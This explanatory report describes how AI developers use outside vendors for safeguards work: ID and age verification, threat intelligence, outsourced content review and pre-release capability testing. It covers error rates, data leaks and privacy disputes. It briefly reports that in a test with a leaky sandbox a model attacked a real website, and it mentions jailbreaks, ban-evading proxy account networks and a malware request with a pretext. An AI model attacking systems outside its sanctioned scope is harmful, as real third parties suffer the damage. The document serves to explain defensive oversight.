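# Third-party vendors in AI safeguards work: user verification, threat intelligence, process outsourcing and capability evaluation

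## What safeguards work do AI developers buy from outside firms?

Safeguards are the policies, tools and staff an AI developer uses to prevent, detect and respond to misuse of its models. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta do much of this work themselves and hand parts of it to vendors, which in this report means outside organisations that do safeguards work for a developer under an agreement, whether or not they are paid. Some vendors check users' passports, while others track criminal groups, supply staff to review suspicious conversations, or test whether an unreleased model could help someone break into a computer network.

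Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes one company's safeguards work as a whole, which helps show where vendors fit. The safeguards team writes the usage policy, which sets out what customers may do with Claude, Anthropic's family of models, and advises the staff who train Claude on which requests it should decline. Before a release, the team tests whether the model keeps to the policy on subjects such as child exploitation and self-harm, whether it treats different users evenly, and how far it would help someone attempting a cyberattack or building a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. When tests showed that a tool for operating a computer could make spam easier to produce, the team responded before launch by building new detection methods and a way to switch the tool off for suspect accounts.

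After a model is released, classifiers scan conversations for violations as they happen. At Anthropic, these classifiers are versions of Claude that the team has adapted to spot particular violations. When a classifier flags a conversation, the team can steer the model's answer, block it, warn the account holder or close the account. Investigators also look across many accounts for campaigns that would seem harmless if each conversation were viewed alone.

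Outsiders contribute to most of these stages. During the 2024 US election, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, helped Anthropic find out when Claude might give outdated voting information, and Anthropic added a banner pointing users to better sources. ThroughLine, which specialises in online crisis support, advises on conversations about self-harm. Government bodies and private companies take part in the weapons and cyber tests, and investigators compare Anthropic's records with outside data on known threats.

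*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an independent 2026 report from the AI governance research institute GovAI, divides current practice into five interventions: filtering the data a model learns from, training it further to shape its behaviour, monitoring its use, controlling who has access, and evaluating it before deployment. The vendors discussed below work almost entirely on the last three, which suggests that developers tend to keep the first two in-house. Advice like ThroughLine's informs how a model is trained, but none of the four kinds of vendor does the training, which is the developer's core business.

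### The four categories in Anthropic's job posting

On 19 March 2026 Anthropic advertised for a *Vendor and Contract Manager, Safeguards*. The posting, now closed, covers six kinds of outside relationship: verification, threat intelligence, process outsourcing, capability evaluation, civil society consultation and research collaboration. It lists only the first four under vendor selection, where the manager weighs capability and price against what Anthropic's own staff could do. It groups consultation and research with "novel" agreements that do not suit ordinary purchasing. That group also includes model red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model or its safeguards fail), although red-teaming is closely related to capability evaluation.

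Anthropic did not define any of the categories in the posting, so the definitions that follow are based on what developers and their suppliers can be seen doing.

**User verification** means checking an account holder's identity, age or business registration. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the company Persona collects a photo of a government ID and sometimes a live selfie. For an organisation, it also collects the legal name, address and registration number. Persona holds the images, but Anthropic sets the rules for their use and can access the records, for instance when a user appeals.

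**Threat intelligence** is collected and analysed information about hostile actors, their methods and their infrastructure. Much of it comes as indicators, which are pieces of data that tie activity to a known threat. An indicator can be an IP address, an email address or a file hash (a short code computed from a file and used to identify it). Another job posting, Anthropic's *Threat Collections Engineer*, is for someone to connect the company's investigations to VirusTotal, Censys and Urlscan, which hold data on suspicious files, internet-facing machines and web pages respectively. The engineer would also bring in news feeds and material from partners. OpenAI expects its threat investigators to use "vendor data" as well as its internal records and open sources.

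**Process outsourcing**, also called business process outsourcing or BPO, means handing a repeatable, staffed task to an outside firm. In safeguards work, the task is usually reviewing content that software has flagged. OpenAI's public list of sub-processors (companies that handle customer data on its behalf) names TaskUs and Accenture as content moderators and Cinder as the provider of the moderation software. TaskUs does the work in the Philippines, and Accenture does it in the United States, Canada and the Philippines. OpenAI may share samples of flagged content with these firms, so they do not see most customer traffic.

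**Capability evaluation** is structured testing of what a model can do in a field such as biology or hacking. Outside evaluators include METR, a nonprofit that has tested models for Anthropic, and Irregular, a company whose cybersecurity tests OpenAI has used. An evaluator may need access to a model months before its public release, or to a version with some safeguards switched off.

| Category | What the vendor delivers | Unit bought | What the vendor must see | Typical failure |
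|---|---|---|---|---|
| User verification | A finding on whether a person or business is who the account holder claims | A check | Identity documents, selfies, business registration details | A genuine user fails, or an impostor passes |
| Threat intelligence | Indicators and reports on hostile actors | A subscription | Abuse patterns, if the developer shares them for comparison | An old or mistaken indicator points to an innocent account, or a new actor is missing from the data |
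| Process outsourcing | Decisions on a queue of cases | Staff hours | User content, usually flagged samples | Reviewers make wrong or inconsistent decisions |
| Capability evaluation | Findings on what a model can do | A study | Unreleased models | A badly configured test environment, or a test that misses a capability |

The units are the usual commercial forms, not terms from Anthropic's contracts, and actual agreements can mix them. The failures are better documented. Anthropic lists blurry photos, expired documents and mistyped registration numbers among the reasons a legitimate user may fail an identity check. Its threat collections engineer would have to work with investigators to reduce false positives. For capability evaluation, SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* recounts a 2026 case in which Irregular's supposedly isolated environment could reach the internet.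 A fictional target in the exercise shared its name with a real domain, and OpenAI's model attacked the real site.

How closely a developer supervises a vendor probably depends more on what information the vendor must see than on the price. A leak from a verification vendor exposes customers' passports. A leak from an evaluator could expose an unreleased model, or methods for getting dangerous help from it. Subscribing to a threat feed can be nearly harmless by comparison, because the information mostly flows to the developer.

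### Do other developers divide the work in the same way?

OpenAI buys or uses most of the same things, but its public documents divide them differently. *Operations Enablement Program Manager, User Safety & Risk Operations*, an OpenAI job posting, covers human review and divides the work mainly between automation, outsourced staff and employees. The manager decides how much of each to use, based on risk, quality, cost and how settled the workflow is. The manager also holds outsourcing firms to their service-level agreements, the contract terms that set measurable targets such as accuracy and turnaround time, and plans the remedy when a firm falls short. The job does not include verification, threat intelligence or model testing.

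OpenAI checks identities and, according to its help page *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*, may ask users for a copy of a government ID. Yet its sub-processor list contains no identity-verification firm and no capability evaluator. Okta is on the list, but for user authentication, which establishes that someone can log in to an account and gives little evidence of who they are. OpenAI may still buy either service, because the list covers suppliers that process customer data for the API and for business and education products. An evaluator may never handle such data, and a firm that checks consumers would not have to be listed.

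Google groups this work differently from Anthropic. A Google job posting makes a single vendor operations manager responsible for human review, adversarial red-teaming and "novel testing" of generative AI. Anthropic would class the human review as process outsourcing and the red-teaming as a special agreement.

Meta's public statements about vendors are mostly about moderating posts on Facebook and Instagram, not preventing misuse of its AI models. For this moderation, Meta (2026) plans to rely less on third-party vendors and more on AI systems over the next few years. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture among the firms whose moderators Meta has paid. There is some evidence that Meta also buys model testing. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that all three companies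 used the same evaluator.

The four categories are one company's way of organising its purchases. They are useful because each involves a different product and a different kind of access, but some suppliers do not fit neatly into one. In July 2026, Persona and Yoti provided both identity verification and "fraud and abuse detection", according to a copy of Anthropic's supplier list kept by ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' terms. Sift and Arkose Labs provided only fraud and abuse detection, which falls somewhere between verification and threat intelligence. Nutun and Boldr were listed as providing user support, which is not enough evidence to count them as content reviewers.

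### One suspicious account, four functions

A hypothetical case shows how the functions depend on each other. A user whose account is three days old asks a model to finish a program that copies the passwords saved in a web browser and sends them to a remote server. The user says the program is for a penetration test, an attack that a company commissions on its own systems to find weaknesses.

Months earlier, before the model's release, an outside firm evaluated its capabilities and found that it could write working password-stealing code with little guidance. The developer then built a classifier for such requests. If the evaluator had missed this capability, the developer might have made the classifier less strict or not built it at all, and nobody would be looking at this account.

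The classifier flags the conversation, and a sample goes to a reviewer at an outsourcing firm, who works from a playbook the developer wrote. The code clearly counts as malware, but the playbook doesn't cover users who claim to have permission for a penetration test, so the reviewer passes the case up to one of the developer's employees. A hurried reviewer might instead believe the user and close the case, ending the investigation.

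The employee, an investigator, takes the server address out of the code and looks it up in the data from a threat intelligence vendor. It matches an indicator for a group that sells stolen passwords. The investigator then searches the developer's own logs and finds two more accounts that have mentioned the same address. This is strong evidence but not proof, because an address that criminals used last year may now belong to an innocent customer.

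The developer therefore suspends the account and asks its holder to verify their identity. If the user doesn't complete the check, the developer has lost little by asking. A valid passport and a matching face establish the user's name, but many criminals have valid passports, and a passport does not show that any company ordered a test. To establish that, the developer needs other evidence, such as proof of the user's job and of the client's permission. Anthropic has a separate Cyber Verification Program, through which security professionals can apply for access to uses that its safeguards otherwise restrict.

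The developer makes the final decision. *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Access Controls & Identity* (2026), Anthropic's job posting for the staff who handle such cases, makes the employee responsible for what Anthropic asks of users, what passes and what evidence restores access. Contractors help work through the queue, and the employee checks their output. Verification can also come before the classifier, for example if a developer asks for identification before granting access to a sensitive feature.

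### Who is not a vendor

Government institutes do some of the same testing. In its Transparency Hub, a public account of its safety practices, Anthropic lists the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation alongside METR as organisations that have evaluated its models. Whom an organisation works for is a better way to distinguish vendors from government institutes than whether it is paid, since a vendor may work for nothing. A government institute answers to a state and tests models for the state's purposes, and a developer that dislikes its work cannot replace it with a competitor.

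In civil society consultations, developers get advice on what a policy should permit, often from groups that know the people a bad policy would hurt. In research collaborations, the parties seek knowledge that neither has yet, so they cannot specify the result in advance as they can with an identity check. These categories overlap. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's work on election answers, for example, was both an expert consultation and, in effect, a test of the model.

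User verification is when a developer hires a firm to check a customer. The word "verification" has another common meaning in AI governance, which is checking whether a developer's claims about its models and safety practices are true. Embedded evaluators increasingly do this auditing. They are outsiders who work inside a developer with access comparable to an employee's. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire for assessments inside the company, with access that can extend to source code and training data. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture also moderates content for OpenAI, so the same company can audit one developer while working as an outsourcing vendor for another.

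## How does a verification vendor establish who a user is, and how reliable is the result?

An identity check has to establish whether a document is genuine and whether the person presenting it is the person it describes. A vendor needs to check both, because a stolen passport can pass the first test and a forged passport with the user's own photo can pass the second.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes the procedure in detail in its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025). NIST writes the guidelines for government services, so AI developers don't have to follow them. They are still a useful benchmark, because Persona's check for Anthropic is the same kind of procedure and NIST sets a maximum error rate for most of the steps.

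### The steps of a check

The user starts by photographing an identity document. Anthropic requires the physical card or passport and rejects photocopies, screenshots, photos of photos and the digital driving licences that some US states issue. A forger can edit an image file far more easily than a physical document. For the same reason, NIST requires live capture, in which the vendor's software takes the picture during the session, and a check that the document is in front of the camera.

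Software then identifies the type of document, compares the layout with genuine examples, and looks for missing security features and signs of tampering. It also extracts the name, date of birth, document number and expiry date. Many documents carry some of this information twice, once in print and once in a barcode or in the machine-readable lines at the foot of a passport's photo page. NIST requires vendors to compare the two, which catches a forger who changes the printed birth date but not the barcode. Vendors must also compare the data with an outside source, such as the office that issued the document. That is presumably much easier for a Maryland driving licence than for a passport from a country that gives outsiders no access to its records.

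The next step is a selfie, which both OpenAI and Anthropic ask for only in some cases. Without one, the check shows little more than that the user had somebody's document.

A liveness check tests whether the selfie comes from a person present at the camera rather than from a photo, a mask or a generated video. An active check requires the user to do something, such as turn their head, while a passive check only analyses the image. Attackers can also bypass the camera with an injection attack, in which software feeds a prepared video into the session as if the phone had just recorded it. Generative AI has made these videos better and cheaper to produce. NIST tells vendors to look for virtual cameras, emulated phones and traces of known deepfake tools, but concedes that these defences don't cover every case.

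If the selfie passes, software compares it with the portrait on the document. It converts each face into a set of numbers, calculates how similar the two sets are, and declares a match if the score is above a threshold. A higher threshold stops more lookalikes but also rejects more honest people, such as those whose passport photo is nine years old. NIST requires the same threshold for everyone and doesn't allow any demographic group's error rate to be more than 25% higher than the overall rate.

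The vendor may then search other records. NIST requires a check that the applicant is alive, and recommends checks on the device, the age of the phone account and any earlier reports of fraud. Commercial vendors also offer screening against sanctions lists and lists of politically exposed persons, people in prominent public positions whom banks watch for signs of bribery. A match on such a list is weak evidence by itself, since many people share a name.

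Finally, the vendor returns a result, and the developer decides what to do with it. Anthropic gives users several attempts to pass, then a form for asking staff to review their case. OpenAI's help page *API Organization Verification* says that nobody can manually override a result or explain a particular decision, though some users may get a retry or an appeal. However, a user who fails OpenAI's check keeps whatever access they already had.

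### How often is the result wrong?

A false acceptance occurs when an impostor or forged document passes, and a false rejection occurs when an honest user or genuine document fails. The two rates are easy to misread because they have different denominators. For example, a 2% false acceptance rate means that 2% of impostors pass, which is different from the share of accepted users who are impostors.

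The best recent measurements come from the Remote Identity Validation Rally, a series of tests run by the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Microblink's *Separating Signal from Noise* (2026), a webinar announcement from a participating vendor, places the tests between July 2025 and January 2026. For each measure, DHS set a "threshold" that a system should meet to count as effective and a stricter "goal".

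| Step | NIST's limit on false acceptance | NIST's limit on false rejection | What DHS measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document check | 10% of fraudulent documents | 10% of genuine documents | Five of 7 systems missed the false acceptance threshold and four missed the false rejection threshold |
| Liveness check | Under 7% of attacks | None given | The best of 18 systems stopped every attack and rejected 6% of genuine users |
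| Face match | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Ten of 16 systems met all the thresholds and five met all the goals |

The document check is the weak point. According to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*, one system rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and still accepted over 10% of fraudulent ones. Only Microblink's system did well on both measures. Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* reports that Microblink's system accepted 0.88% of fraudulent documents and rejected 3.15% of genuine ones. Incode's system rejected only 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.79% of fraudulent ones.

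Face matching went much better, at least against random strangers. DHS tested it with 1,632 volunteers and three ordinary phone models, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Paravision reported 26 false matches in nearly 8 million comparisons between different people. But a criminal choosing a stolen passport will pick one whose owner resembles them if they can. When DHS compared people who were demographically similar, the median system made 11 times as many false matches, and only seven of the 16 systems had an acceptable rate, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. Three systems had the opposite problem and failed to match more than half of the genuine users to their own documents.

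These numbers may not carry over to AI developers, for two reasons. First, DHS published the results under aliases, and these reports don't name Persona among the vendors that have identified themselves, so the figures show the range across the industry rather than Persona's own performance. Second, the test used American documents. Biometric Update reports that the genuine ones came from Maryland and California, while Microblink puts the set at more than 2,000 documents from 24 states. Either way, the test did not cover foreign documents such as Indonesian identity cards, whereas Anthropic accepts documents from most countries. Biometric Update also reported that results in an earlier DHS round varied even with the US state that issued the licence and the phone that photographed it.

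Attackers can pick the weakest step in a verification process, so a vendor's overall false acceptance rate is closer to that of its worst step than to the product of all of them. Someone with a stolen passport will pass the document check and only needs to get past the face match and the liveness check. Someone who puts their own photo in a forged passport will match it easily and only has to fool the document check. Multiplying a 1% error rate for documents by a 0.01% error rate for faces gives an impostor a one in a million chance, which is too low for most real attacks. False rejections do accumulate, since an honest user has to pass every step. A vendor that only just met NIST's limits for documents and faces would reject about 11% of honest users before counting liveness failures.

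### What a failed check tells the developer

Suppose 100,000 people apply, 1% of them are impostors, and the check has a false acceptance rate of 2% and a false rejection rate of 3%. Of the 1,000 impostors, 20 pass and 980 fail. Of the 99,000 honest users, 2,970 fail. The developer rejects 3,950 people in total, and 75% of them are honest.

The table repeats the calculation with the rates that Microblink and Incode achieved on documents alone.

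| Check | False acceptance | False rejection | Impostors let in | Honest users rejected | Honest share of all those rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative | 2% | 3% | 20 | 2,970 | 75% |
| Microblink's rates | 0.88% | 3.15% | 9 | about 3,120 | 76% |
| Incode's rates | 13.79% | 0.6% | 138 | 594 | 41% |

Which vendor is better depends on how much harm an admitted impostor could do. Microblink's numbers look well worth annoying about 2,500 more customers when the check controls access to a model that can write working exploits, but they might not be for a routine age check.

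The share of impostors among the applicants matters at least as much as the vendor's error rates. If a developer checks only accounts that its own systems have flagged, perhaps 30% of those users are impostors. With the same illustrative error rates, only 7% of the people rejected would be honest. A failed check is therefore decent evidence against a flagged account, but poor evidence against an ordinary one. Developers that check everybody who wants a feature thus have a good reason to allow generous retries, although retries also help impostors. An attacker with five independent attempts at a 2% false acceptance rate gets in almost 10% of the time.

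### Checking businesses

The vendor relies on registers to verify a business, because it can't use facial comparison. OpenAI may ask for the organisation's legal name, address, tax or registration number and official documents, plus evidence that the applicant has authority to act for it. The review can include checking these details against official registration or tax records, and what OpenAI calls compliance or risk screening.

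Business verification establishes that a company exists and that a named person claims to represent it, but it is much weaker evidence of what the company does. In many countries anyone can register a company in a few days for a small fee, and its details will match the register because the company is real. So OpenAI also asks for accurate information about the organisation's activities and how it intends to use the product, which is harder to check against a database.

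### Estimating age

Age assurance is any method of establishing whether a user is old enough. The strongest method is checking an identity document. The alternative is estimating age from a selfie, which doesn't require the user's name or document number.

Age estimation has improved steadily but is still approximate. NIST reported in 2014 that the best software was wrong by an average of 4.3 years. Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut* reports that in the February 2026 update of NIST's continuing tests, the best average errors were 2.9 years for women overall and 2.5 years for South Asian women. An average error of two or three years is too large to tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old.

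The usual solution is to add a buffer above the legal age. A shop can ask for ID from everyone who looks under 25, even though the legal age is 18, and software can do the same. NIST tests this as "Challenge 25". In its first round, in 2024, software wrongly judged between about 5% and 35% of underage people to be over 25 in photos like those submitted with applications, according to Biometric Update. The buffer also means that adults in their early twenties must still show a document.

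Children's ages are even harder to estimate. Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans* gives 2024 results for a test of identifying 13- to 16-year-olds. Yoti's software, the most accurate for that age group, correctly identified 57% of them and wrongly included 8% of children aged 8 to 12.

Persona provides age verification for OpenAI, according to Fortune (Gioino, 2026). In January 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would predict users' ages from how they use their accounts, and that adults mistaken for minors could correct this through Persona. Most users therefore never use Persona. Anthropic's supplier list includes Yoti under identity verification, which doesn't establish that Anthropic buys age estimates from it.

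### What OpenAI and Anthropic use the checks for

OpenAI introduced its Verified Organization status in April 2025 as a condition for using some of its more advanced models through the API. It has since widened the requirement, and may now ask for identity verification, business verification or both before a customer can use certain products, features, models or programmes. Advertisers currently need only the business check. Approval for one product doesn't automatically carry over to another, and each person can verify only one account or organisation.

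Anthropic may ask users to verify their identity when they try to use particular capabilities, during what the company calls routine integrity checks, or as part of other safety and compliance measures. Under a privacy policy due to take effect on 8 July 2026, a user whose account is flagged for possible fraud may also be able to appeal by verifying their identity instead of losing the account immediately, according to Windows Report's *Anthropic May Require Some Claude Users to Verify Identity With Government IDs*.

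The stakes are highest in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders can make the same request. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* describes the checks for Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI's programme for security professionals. Persona checks applicants' government IDs, and OpenAI also considers signals such as the health of the user's device.

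OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows what verification gave users in May 2026, when there were three levels of access. When asked to write a demonstration attack for a publicly known software flaw, the standard version of GPT-5.5 refused and offered safer help. For a verified member of the programme, the same model wrote the attack but would not run it against a live website. That required GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model that OpenAI gave to a smaller group under stronger verification and closer monitoring. OpenAI said it did not intend this first version of GPT-5.5-Cyber to be significantly more capable than GPT-5.5, so verification mostly changed which requests the model would carry out.

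Anthropic has moved in the same direction. Until recently its programme had a single level of access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as updated on 6 October 2026, describes three tiers, which cover models from Claude Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 onwards and are open only to paying customers. Applicants verify their identity, describe their security work and attest to the security controls that their tier requires. According to the application instructions, independent researchers can currently get only the Defense tier. Even with a verified identity, they get less access than an organisation can, which suggests that Anthropic puts more weight on having an accountable institution behind the user than on verifying who the user is.

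Similarly, when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it announced a special access programme that would let vetted life-science customers use a less restricted version.

### Bought, rented and proxy accounts

The check connects a person to an account on one particular day. Everything afterwards depends on that person remaining the one who uses it.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of breaking its terms by distilling Claude, which means training weaker models on its answers. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 per account. Some of the traffic came through proxy services, which buy access and resell it. One proxy network ran over 20,000 accounts at the same time, mixed the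 distillation traffic with other customers' unrelated requests, and replaced each account that Anthropic banned.

This is Anthropic's own account of its competitors. Anthropic bases the attributions on IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies. None of the three competitors had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the story. OpenAI, which has a similar interest, provides some support. It told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions, according to Just Security.

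Anthropic does not claim that the holders of the 24,000 accounts had passed an ID check, and TechRadar reported the rollout of checks through Persona only in April 2026, so the accounts should not be counted as 24,000 failures of identity verification. Anthropic responded by tightening verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it identified as the routes that fraudsters exploited most. Applicants using these routes claim to belong to a type of organisation, which a passport can't confirm.

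A universal ID check would have made the proxy network more expensive to run, but might not have stopped it. At a false acceptance rate of 2%, an operator using fake identities would need about a million attempts to open 20,000 accounts, and a vendor would almost certainly notice that. But the operator could instead pay real people to verify themselves with their own documents and hand over their logins. The error rates above don't apply to this method, because every step of the check gives the correct result. OpenAI's limit of one account or organisation per person is probably the most useful rule here, because it forces the operator to recruit a new person for each account.

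Vendors can enforce such a limit by searching for the same face among earlier applicants. NIST permits this but allows a false match in up to one search in 1,000. It therefore requires a human to review the result before the vendor turns anyone away, since the applicant could be, for example, an earlier applicant's twin.

OpenAI has also tried to stop accounts from changing hands after verification. Since 1 September 2026, individual members of Trusted Access for Cyber must log in with a hardware-backed passkey, a credential that stays on a physical device and is very difficult to copy. This is a strong defence against someone who steals a verified researcher's password, but a weaker one against a researcher who sells access, because the researcher can send the device to the buyer or log in and submit other people's requests. The developer's investigators are responsible for catching this,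 and they can do so only from the account's later behaviour.

### Honest users without the right document

Many honest users don't have an acceptable document, contrary to the assumption in the worked example. Anthropic rejects temporary paper IDs, student cards, expired documents and anything without a photo. OpenAI has similar rules and only accepts IDs from supported countries and territories, although it does accept residence permits and US work permits.

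For people who can't complete the normal procedure, NIST's solution is a trusted referee, a trained staff member who can make a judgment about their case. NIST's examples of people who may need one include disabled and older people, homeless people, victims of identity theft and people displaced by natural disasters. It also recommends that vendors accept references, meaning people who can vouch for the applicant. Anthropic's help form could serve the same purpose if the staff who answer it are allowed to accept other evidence, but the company hasn't promised that. OpenAI's rule against manual overrides seems to leave less room for such judgments.

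How much losing access matters depends on what the user can no longer use. Losing API access to an advanced model inconveniences most people. It is worse for a security researcher in an unsupported country, whose opponents may be using the same tools through a rented account.

### What happened when verification suppliers leaked?

Any company that collects passports creates a target, and two recent incidents are often cited together as proof. They were very different in kind.

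In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that an intruder had accessed data through an outside customer-service supplier. Discord estimated that about 70,000 users may have had photos of their government IDs exposed. It named the supplier as 5CA, which denied that its systems were involved or that it had handled government IDs for Discord. The photos came from people who had appealed against a decision about their age, so the leak was in the appeals process and not in the automated check. A company can lose the benefit of a very secure check if it lets users email passport photos to its support desk. Anthropic's arrangement avoids this in principle, since the images stay with Persona even during an appeal.

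In the Persona incident, three security researchers found 2,456 files of code, about 53 megabytes, at an openly accessible web address that Persona used for government-related work. Their report, published on 16 February 2026, described a large-scale identity surveillance setup, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). The files were source maps, which let programmers read the compressed code that runs in a visitor's browser. Gioino reports that the files showed Persona's software could check faces against watchlists and screen people against lists of politically exposed persons.

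In *Post-incident review*, Harris (2026), Persona's director of security, accepts the central finding that the files should not have been accessible. An engineer had created the site on 4 February to test a new server arrangement and left the source maps on to make debugging easier. Persona took the site down 24 minutes after its security team heard of the report. Harris writes that the site held no customer data, passwords or keys, and that the exposed code was functionally the same as the code any browser downloads when someone visits Persona's dashboard. He blames an unclear policy and a lack of automatic scanning, and announces a ban on public source maps along with software to block them.

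The researchers and Persona disagree about what the code meant. The researchers said the site had FedRAMP authorisation, the US government's security approval for cloud services. Harris replies that Persona was still seeking approval, and that the test site was separate from the environment it had prepared for FedRAMP. The site's name, "onyx", had prompted speculation about a link to a surveillance product of the same name that US immigration authorities had used, but Harris says the engineer named it after a Pokémon. Persona later told Malwarebytes that it works with no federal agency and that no customer uses all 269 of the checks in its software (*Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say*, 2026).

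The public evidence suggests that the February incident revealed what Persona's product can do but did not expose users' identity documents, though the assurance that no data was at risk comes from Persona. It is still unclear which checks run on a particular ChatGPT or Claude user. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, had published his emails with the researchers and promised to answer the 11 of their 18 questions that were still open.

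### The privacy objections and the replies

The simplest objection is that users can't verify what happens to their documents. TechRadar reported fears that the data would be stored and used for other purposes. Anthropic says it doesn't train models on identity data, asks for the minimum it needs, and doesn't allow anyone to use the data for marketing. It decides how long Persona keeps the data but doesn't give the period on its help page. Persona told Malwarebytes that it only processes data and that its customers control deletion.

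The exact limits are less clear than this suggests, because Anthropic's help page exists in two versions. One lets its partners use the data only to provide and support verification and fraud prevention. The other also lets Persona use the data to improve its ability to prevent fraud, which could allow a Claude user's passport to help improve a product that Persona sells to other companies. There is a reasonable case for allowing this, since a vendor that learns from forgeries at one client will catch more of them at the next, but it differs from the promise to use the data "only to confirm who you are".

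Others object to verification in principle. *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*, from the research and advisory firm Forrester, predicts that some users will leave because they see no reason to show ID for simple searches, and that Anthropic will have to defend the fairness of its appeals process to a very large number of people. It also lists easier tracking of users' activity as a benefit. A privacy advocate would call this a drawback, because people ask chatbots about their health, their marriages and their legal problems, and a verified account makes it easier to attach a legal name to those questions. Anthropic and OpenAI respond mainly by limiting who has to verify. Both describe checks that apply to particular features and circumstances rather than to everyone. Anthropic promises not to share identity data except in response to valid legal demands, and no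 contract with a vendor can remove that exception.

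## What does a threat intelligence vendor know that a developer's own logs do not show?

An AI developer can read everything a user types into its model but sees very little of what that person does elsewhere. A threat intelligence vendor can't read those prompts, but it watches the forums where criminals trade, the servers they attack from and the malware they leave on victims' machines.

A threat intelligence vendor may know that a customer's credentials have been stolen when the developer's own logs do not show it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals companies' data and demands money not to publish it. The attackers stole a victim's API keys, the credentials a program uses to call an AI model, and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In a developer's logs, such traffic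 appears to come from the real customer, who could pass any identity check. A vendor that found the key in a batch of stolen data could have reported the theft much sooner.

The developer usually sees more than a vendor while attackers are still preparing. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned over a year for malicious cyber activity. About 69% of the users wanted help developing attack tools, mostly malware, while only 6.5% used Claude to move through a network they had already broken into. The sample only includes accounts with enough detail to classify, so it may not be typical. But it suggests that a developer can often watch someone write a malicious program before there is a victim, and so before a vendor has anything to collect.

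| Question | What the developer can see | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| What did the user ask for? | The prompts and answers | Only what the user posts or leaks |
| Does one person run several accounts? | Shared payment details, addresses and habits within its own service | The same alias or server on other platforms |
| Is the real customer using the account? | A sudden change in behaviour | The login or key for sale |
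| Which jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) are circulating? | Attempts on its own models | Forum posts and sales, including those aimed at rival models |
| Did the attack work? | Sometimes, if the model carried it out | Infected machines, stolen data and victims' reports |

### From a forum post to a banned account

To collect threat intelligence, a vendor's staff join criminal forums and messaging channels under false identities, and its software scans the internet for servers that look like ones attackers have used. Large vendors also sell security products that record attacks on their clients' networks. For *A different cup of TI?* (2020), Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues interviewed 14 professionals who used paid threat intelligence. One, who worked at a bank, said that vendors can buy data from criminals on the dark web and a bank can't.

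Developers can collect some threat intelligence themselves. Anthropic, for example, monitors social media, messaging platforms and hacker forums. Access is only part of the problem, though, because most posts there are noise. According to *You Can Tell a Cybercriminal by the Company they Keep* (2023), it is hard to extract the most relevant signals rather than the most obvious ones.

The vendor's analysts then work out which pieces belong together and who is behind them. This is hard, partly because every vendor has its own names for the groups it tracks. For example, one vendor uses the name Deep Panda for a group that another calls APT19.

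Customers receive threat intelligence in several forms. Of the 14 professionals whom Bouwman and colleagues interviewed, 71% mentioned indicators, which software can read directly, and as many mentioned written reports on particular groups or attacks. Eight could send questions to the vendor's analysts, typically about ten a year under the contract. Only two mentioned custom alerts, such as a warning that employees' passwords have turned up in stolen data. Alerts may be the most useful form for an AI developer, which needs to know quickly when its customers' logins go on sale. Vendors with original intelligence charged about $100,000 to $650,000 a year at the time, although one buyer had negotiated a price down to a tenth of the original.

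The developer's software compares the indicators with its own records, such as the IP addresses users log in from, their email addresses, and any domains or files in their conversations. A match is a reason to look at an account, but often a poor reason to ban it. *Reading the Tea Leaves*, a 2019 study by Li, Dunn and colleagues, examined 47 feeds of supposedly malicious IP addresses and found that 21 contained addresses belonging to popular websites. Some listed GitHub, Dropbox or Bing. Many innocent people can also share a flagged address, for instance through a company network or a VPN.

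An investigator therefore follows up the match, as in the earlier password-stealing example. If the evidence holds up, the developer can ban the accounts, warn the victims, or refer the case to the police or another company. The investigation may also produce new indicators that the developer can pass on, such as a server address that the user pasted into a prompt.

### Matching uploads against lists of illegal images

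Developers also rely on outside data to recognise child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Anthropic checks the hashes of images users upload against databases of known CSAM. It mentions this check only for its own products, so a business that builds an app on Claude may need its own screening.

The file hashes in a threat feed usually change completely if someone alters a single pixel. Image-screening tools therefore tend to use perceptual hashes, which stay similar when someone resizes or compresses a picture. The tool hashes each upload and flags it if the result is within a set distance of a hash on the list. A larger distance catches more edited copies but also flags more innocent pictures.

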